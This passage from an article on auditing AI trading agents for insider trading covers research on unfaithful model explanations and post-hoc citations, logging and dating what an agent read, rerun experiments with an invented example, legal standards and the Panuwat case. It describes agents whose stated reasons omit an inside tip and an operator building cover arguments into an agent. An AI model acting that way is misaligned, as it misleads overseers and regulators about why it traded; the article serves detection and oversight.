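One study tested whether explanations that failed to mention a hint mattered to the model's answer. In one test, the researchers replaced the whole explanation with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. In another, they made the model unlearn individual steps. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the explanations they could test by unlearning contained a step that mattered to the answer.

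When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts at an explanation. More attempts hardly helped when the hint was in the question's metadata or marked with black squares.

Their argument is a reasonable defence of the explanations, but it doesn't solve the problem with the timing check. The port contract may really have made Halvard more attractive to the agent, but a reviewer still wouldn't learn about the email from a reason that mentions only the contract. The repeated sampling is useful, though. A reviewer could ask the agent for its reason sixteen times and search the replies for the tip, but sixteen replies that don't mention a tip wouldn't prove that there wasn't one.

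### Citing a source that played no part

An agent can also cite something it read but didn't use. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the document was in the model's input, supports the statement and causally affected it. The read log shows whether the document was in the input, and reading the document shows whether it supports the statement, but the timing check can't show whether it affected the statement. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations failed this last condition.

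In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with a smaller model and better controls. The model answered questions using five passages and cited one passage for each sentence of its answer. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of the answer into a passage the model hadn't cited and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon.

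On two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, about one citation in seven moved to the altered passage. The figure was 9.1% on a third set and 2.9% on questions based on other web pages. Three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to search for correct answers did no better overall. The test measures how easily a few matching words can change which passage the model cites, so one in seven isn't the error rate for ordinary citations. But a trading agent that writes its reason after choosing the trade could pick a source the same way, by looking for an article with the right words.

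### Dating everything the agent read

The first remedy is to extend the timing check from the cited facts to the whole read log:

1. List every item in the input of every model call that contributed to the decision. Trace notes and messages from other agents back to the items behind them.
2. Find the first public time of each item, whether or not the agent cited it.
3. Flag any item that wasn't public at the decision time, and any whose first public time is unknown.
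4. For each flagged item, decide whether it would probably have moved a share price, and whose.
5. Compare those companies with the ones the agent traded.

In the Halvard example, the email has no public source before Thursday, so step 3 flags it even though the agent never mentioned it.

Dating everything the agent read is manageable because agents read the same things repeatedly. An agent that decides every five minutes makes 78 decisions in a 6.5-hour trading day. If it reads 60 items each time, the log will contain 4,680 readings, but perhaps only 400 different texts. Software can date most of these, since prices come from the exchange and filings from the regulator's website. If it can date 97% of them, a person has to date the other 12.

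Many items that aren't public are harmless, such as the owner's instructions, the account balance and research that the operator has paid for. In step 4, a reviewer has to use judgement to separate such items from inside information. The reviewer should do this before seeing what the agent traded, as in AStockArena's check for omitted facts.

A flag doesn't show that the agent would have acted differently without the item. In Feng and colleagues' system, a decision card would show how much the item contributed, but an agent that writes its own orders needs a different test.

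### Rerunning the decision without the tip

An investigator can't make a human trader forget a tip and decide again. With a trading agent, something close to this is possible:

1. Rebuild the exact input from the log, and use the same model version and settings.
2. Run the unchanged decision many times, and count how often the agent buys the same share.
3. Remove the tip, including every copy of it, and run the decision the same number of times.
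4. Do the same with the cited news removed, and again with an unrelated item removed.
5. Compare the counts.

The unchanged runs are essential. One version of Khan and Bhuyan's experiment used only passages that the model had already cited for another sentence, so the citation rate without the planted words was 100%. With the planted words, it was 79% to 90%, which would look like strong evidence that the words attracted the citation if the unchanged rate were not known. The unrelated item in step 4 serves a similar purpose, because shortening the input could change the agent's decision regardless of which text was removed.

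The count should come from the order, not from the agent's discussion of it. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) compared what poker-playing models said they would do with what they did. When software inferred the stated decision from free text, it found a mismatch in 22% to 26% of cases for two of the models. The mismatch fell below 2% when the models had to state their decision in a fixed format, so most of the apparent inconsistency came from the software misreading the text.

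Suppose the reviewer runs each version of the Halvard decision 200 times, with these invented results:

| Version of the input | Runs in which the agent bought Halvard | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 164 | 82% |
| Email removed | 38 | 19% |
| Port contract removed | 158 | 79% |
| Unrelated item removed | 161 | 80.5% |

Removing the email that contained the tip lowers the purchase rate by 63 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55 to 71. Removing the contract, which the agent gave as its reason, lowers the rate by 3 points, which could easily be chance, so the stated reason had little or no effect on the decision.

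The counts also imply a probability of at least about 77% that the original purchase depended on the email. The agent buys in 82 of 100 runs with the email and in 19 of 100 runs without it. At most 19 of the 82 purchases would therefore have happened anyway, so at least 63 of the 82, or 77%, depended on the email.

A single rerun without the email would be weak evidence, because the agent fails to buy in 18% of the unchanged runs and could fail to buy in this one even if the email had no effect. Testing every item in the log can also produce false positives. If none of 60 items matters and the reviewer uses the usual 5% threshold, about three will still appear to matter by chance. It is better to start with the items that the dating step flagged.

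### When removing the tip changes nothing

If the purchase rate stays at 82% without the email, the tip may have been irrelevant, or it may have influenced the decision another way. In a team like those in Onyame and colleagues' study, the first agent reads the tip and the second recommends buying. If the reviewer removes the tip only from the third agent's input, that recommendation remains, so the third agent will probably still buy. The reviewer has to remove the tip where it first entered and rerun all three agents in order. The same applies to notes an agent wrote after reading the tip.

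Two sources can also hide each other's effect. If the agent received both the email and a leaked draft announcement, it may buy at the same rate when only one is missing and stop only when both are missing.

A tip may also arrive in fragments that have little effect individually. Bondi and Wheatley explain that an investor generally doesn't break US law by combining pieces of information that are each too minor to count as material, even if some are nonpublic. But a court may consider the pieces together if the investor obtained them improperly, especially from a single source. A reviewer should therefore also try removing everything from the same source together.

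Removing text from the input doesn't remove what the model learned in training, including anything from confidential documents. Rerunning an old decision on a newer model has a similar problem, since the newer model may have learned about the merger from the news. If the provider has withdrawn the original version, there may be no valid way to repeat the decision.

If the agent uses tools, the rerun has to use their saved replies, because a live search would now return the merger announcement. But without the tip, the agent may make a request it didn't make on the day, and the log won't contain a reply to it.

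### Possession and use

Courts also disagree about the difference between having a tip and acting on it. US law prohibits trading "on the basis of" inside information in breach of a duty. Business Law Today, an American Bar Association magazine, describes a disagreement over those words that began in the 1990s. European law handles the question differently.

| Law or case | What matters |
|---|---|
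| *United States v. Teicher* (Second Circuit) | The trader knowingly possessed the information |
| *SEC v. Adler* (Eleventh Circuit) | The trader used it. Possession creates a strong inference of use, which the trader can rebut |
| *United States v. Smith* (Ninth Circuit, criminal) | The trader used it, and the prosecution can't rely on that inference |
| SEC Rule 10b5-1 (2000) | The trader was aware of it when trading |
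| EU Market Abuse Regulation | The trader possessed it. The law presumes use, which the trader can rebut |
| UK Criminal Justice Act 1993 | The trader possessed it, but has a defence if they would have done the same without it |

The SEC wrote Rule 10b5-1 to end the disagreement, but some courts have continued to require proof that the trader used the information, and the Supreme Court hasn't ruled on the question. The EU presumption comes from the Court of Justice's 2009 judgment in *Spector Photo Group*, and a recital to the Market Abuse Regulation repeats it.

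A complete read log makes it much easier to prove that an agent had a piece of information than that a person did. Reruns provide evidence that the agent used it, and they test almost the same question that underlies the British defence. The results above would support the inference that the operator was trying to rebut. Purchase rates of 82% with the email and 80% without it would instead help the operator.

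These rules assume a human trader, however. If an operator never opened the email that the agent read, it isn't obvious that the operator was "aware" of its contents under Rule 10b5-1. The EU regulation has a similar gap. It protects a firm whose internal barriers kept the information from the natural persons who made or influenced the decision. A firm could argue that no natural person made the decision, though a regulator would presumably reply that the barriers failed when the tip reached the agent.

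Rule 10b5-1 also protects trades under a plan that the trader adopted in good faith before learning the inside information, and the plan can be a computer program. This suits a conventional program that buys 100 shares every Monday, but it is a poor fit for a trading agent because the agent reads new text before each decision, and that text can include the inside information.

US and EU rules also differ when a tip makes an agent hold back. Bondi and Wheatley note that US insider trading law doesn't prohibit a decision not to trade. In the EU, cancelling or changing an existing order because of inside information counts as insider dealing, so a reviewer of an EU agent should also date the information behind cancelled or changed orders.

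### An AI analysis as a ready-made defence

Business Law Today describes how a person could use AI to prepare an excuse for insider trading. Someone with a tip about a company asks an AI system to analyse the company's shares, receives a detailed case for buying them, and later claims to have traded on the analysis. The article argues that this could create reasonable doubt, particularly in courts that require proof that the person used the tip. The analysis is little help in courts where knowingly possessing the tip is enough.

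The defence looks weaker if investigators can get the system's records. Suppose the person received the tip at 9:00, requested the analysis at 9:20 and bought at 9:40. The analysis might explain why they went ahead, but it can't explain why they asked about that company twenty minutes after the tip. An analysis from the previous week would be far more convincing.

Investigators could also make the same request to the system about 40 similar companies. If it recommends buying 34 of them, it would have supported almost any choice, and the person must have had some other reason for picking this company. If it recommends only two, the analysis better explains the choice, though the person would still have to show why they requested it.

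An operator could build the same excuse into a trading agent by having it collect public arguments for every purchase. All the arguments might be true and correctly dated. Rerunning the decision with the arguments but without the tip would test whether the arguments alone were enough to produce the trade.

### SEC v. Panuwat

In *SEC v. Panuwat*, the time between reading and trading was revealing. Matthew Panuwat was an executive at Medivation, a drug company that Pfizer was about to buy. In August 2016 the chief executive emailed him about the coming deal. Within minutes, according to the SEC's complaint, he bought short-term options on the shares of Incyte, another drug company. Incyte's shares rose when Medivation and Pfizer announced the deal a few days later.

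Lawyers call this "shadow trading" because the email concerned one company and the trade another. The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading* quotes the trial court's reasoning that the two companies were connected within a niche of the drug industry, so news about Medivation was material to Incyte. A reviewer who searched an agent's read log only for the name of the company it bought could miss such an item. For this reason, the fourth step of the dating procedure is to ask whose share price an item would move.

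A jury found Panuwat liable in April 2024. Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Panuwat* reports that the judge refused him a new trial that September and ordered him to pay $321,000. He appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 11 June 2026. Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (17 June 2026) reports that the court had not yet issued its written ruling.

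The appeal is mainly about duty. Medivation's policy barred employees from using its confidential information to trade in "another publicly traded company", followed by a list that included competitors and partners. Panuwat argues that the list was complete and didn't include Incyte. One judge called the SEC's reading of the policy a "stretch", while another doubted several of Panuwat's arguments. Akin Gump expects that he could win at most a new trial. If the court upholds the verdict, it will be the first federal appeals court to accept the shadow trading theory.

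When the trader is an agent, a gap of a few minutes between reading a tip in an email and placing an order is weaker evidence that the tip influenced the order. A person who places one order a month has roughly a 1 in 800 chance of placing it in any particular ten minutes of trading. An agent that places an order every ten minutes will always trade within ten minutes of reading an email, whatever the email contains. The choice of share is stronger evidence. If the agent spreads its orders evenly over 50 companies, the chance that its next order is for the company affected by the tip is 2%.
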